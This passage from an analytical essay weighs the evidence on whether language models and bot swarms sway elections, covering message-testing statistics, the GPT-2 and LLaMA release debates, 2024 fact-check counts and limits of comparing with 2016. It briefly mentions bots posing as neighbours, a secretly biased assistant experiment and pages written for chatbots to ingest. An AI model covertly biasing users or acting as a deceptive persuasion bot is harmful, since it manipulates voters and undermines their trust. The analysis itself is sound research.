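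Their suggestion that swarms might run millions of small experiments to find the best messages also faces a statistical obstacle. Suppose one message changes 1 vote in 10,000 and another changes 2. A test that meets the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference) needs about 235,000 views of each message to tell them apart. The operation in the first row of the table could compare only two messages this way, and it can't see how anyone voted. Telling a 1 per cent rate of likes from a 2 per cent rate takes only about 2,300 views of each message, so rapid testing would mostly find messages that people like, which may not be the ones that change votes. An operator could get around this by first testing messages on paid volunteers, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they trained a model to predict which replies would change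 people's opinions.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, doubt that persistence alone would persuade people. They cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also note that people rarely change their politics to match a romantic partner's, and ask why an AI companion would be more persuasive.

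The advertising experiment is strong evidence about repetition, though it did not test messages that reply to people or appear to come from friends. The comparison with partners is weaker evidence, because people tend to choose partners who already share their views, which leaves little to change. The eight-week experiment with a secretly biased assistant is closer to the situation considered here, and its small effect supports the sceptics, but it used one assistant rather than many accounts posing as neighbours.

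Better text can also serve aims other than persuasion. A swarm of bots could harass a journalist until she stops writing, or fill the web with pages meant for chatbots to read. The lack of a measurable effect on votes in 2016 is not evidence about either of these uses.

### The record of forecasts

People have repeatedly predicted that automated text would soon disrupt elections. The "chatbots" that made headlines in 2016 could not hold a conversation. Adams predicted in 2017 that influence campaigns would soon use neural networks. They eventually did, but judging by the known cases, it happened several years later than Adams expected.

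When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, one of its main reasons for holding back the most capable versions was that people might use them to generate misinformation. The decision set off a debate about openness that continues today. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor and restrict its users, but Goldstein and colleagues note that this can make it harder for outside researchers to reproduce and improve the model.

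OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, a year before the next presidential election. Kapoor and Narayanan report that fears of AI-generated misinformation in that election did not come true. The delayed release can't explain this, since anyone could download the model by then. OpenAI was right about what the model could do, as Weiss's experiment with Medicaid comments had just shown, but it wrongly assumed that operators would rush to use it. They still had cheap human writers, and the model's output needed sorting by hand.

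News outlets reported similar fears when Meta released its LLaMA model openly in 2023. By late 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA or another language model to persuade voters on a large scale. Operators did adopt such models, though, including those behind the pro-Trump network that Clemson researchers exposed in 2024.

The forecasts for 2024 were the most dramatic. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In *Sleeper Social Bots*, Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) predicted that bots with language models would "exponentially amplify political un-truths online". They had built such bots and let them spread lies about an invented ballot measure on a private social network, where students failed to identify the bots. But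 the researchers had brought the students there to discuss the measure, so the bots did not have to find an audience.

The computer scientist Hany Farid made a vaguer forecast in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024). He wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the election, but that nobody knew by how much. Even a tiny effect would make that forecast correct.

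Simon and Altay collected counts of what fact-checkers and researchers found:

| Material examined | Share made with AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| False claims about the American election collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections worldwide | Less than 1% |

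The Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and no evidence that they affected the result. In the United States, PolitiFact cited the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and hurricane relief.

These counts refute the prediction of a flood of deepfakes, but they are much weaker evidence about text. A fact-checker can judge whether a claim is false but usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it, so a model's post repeating the story about pets would look like any other. The network that the Clemson researchers found could have been almost entirely missing from these counts. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects in 2024 but not subtle ones,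 which seems right.

The sceptics' forecasts about elections have held up better than their view of the technology. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them. In 2025 Simon and Altay cited research in which language models were no more persuasive than the best existing messages. By 2026 newer models had proved more persuasive than both campaign advertisements and champion debaters. The failed predictions of 2019 and 2024 are a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but they concerned weaker models, so they do not prove that the next forecast will fail.

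### How the comparison with 2016 can mislead

Public lists include only the operations that somebody caught. Goldstein and colleagues note that these lists probably undercount operations, and the operators who hide best may also be the most skilled at persuasion. But an operation can also escape notice because hardly anyone reads it. The 2016 survey panel relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts, so it missed any that Twitter had overlooked.

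Platforms have changed too. The Internet Research Agency worked for years before most companies were looking for it, while Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations between 2016 and the beginning of 2023. In this respect 2016 was unusually easy for operators, and a similar campaign might do worse today. But cooperation between American officials and technology companies had declined by the 2026 midterms. Feeds that recommend posts from strangers may also give a well-written message from an unknown account a better chance of reaching people than it had on Twitter in 2016, although the "Fish Food" case suggests that followers still matter more.

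Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that generative AI might do more harm elsewhere. The 2016 American presidential race was especially hard to influence because both candidates were famous and received constant coverage for months. In a local election with no newspaper, voters might see little about a candidate besides disinformation before they vote.
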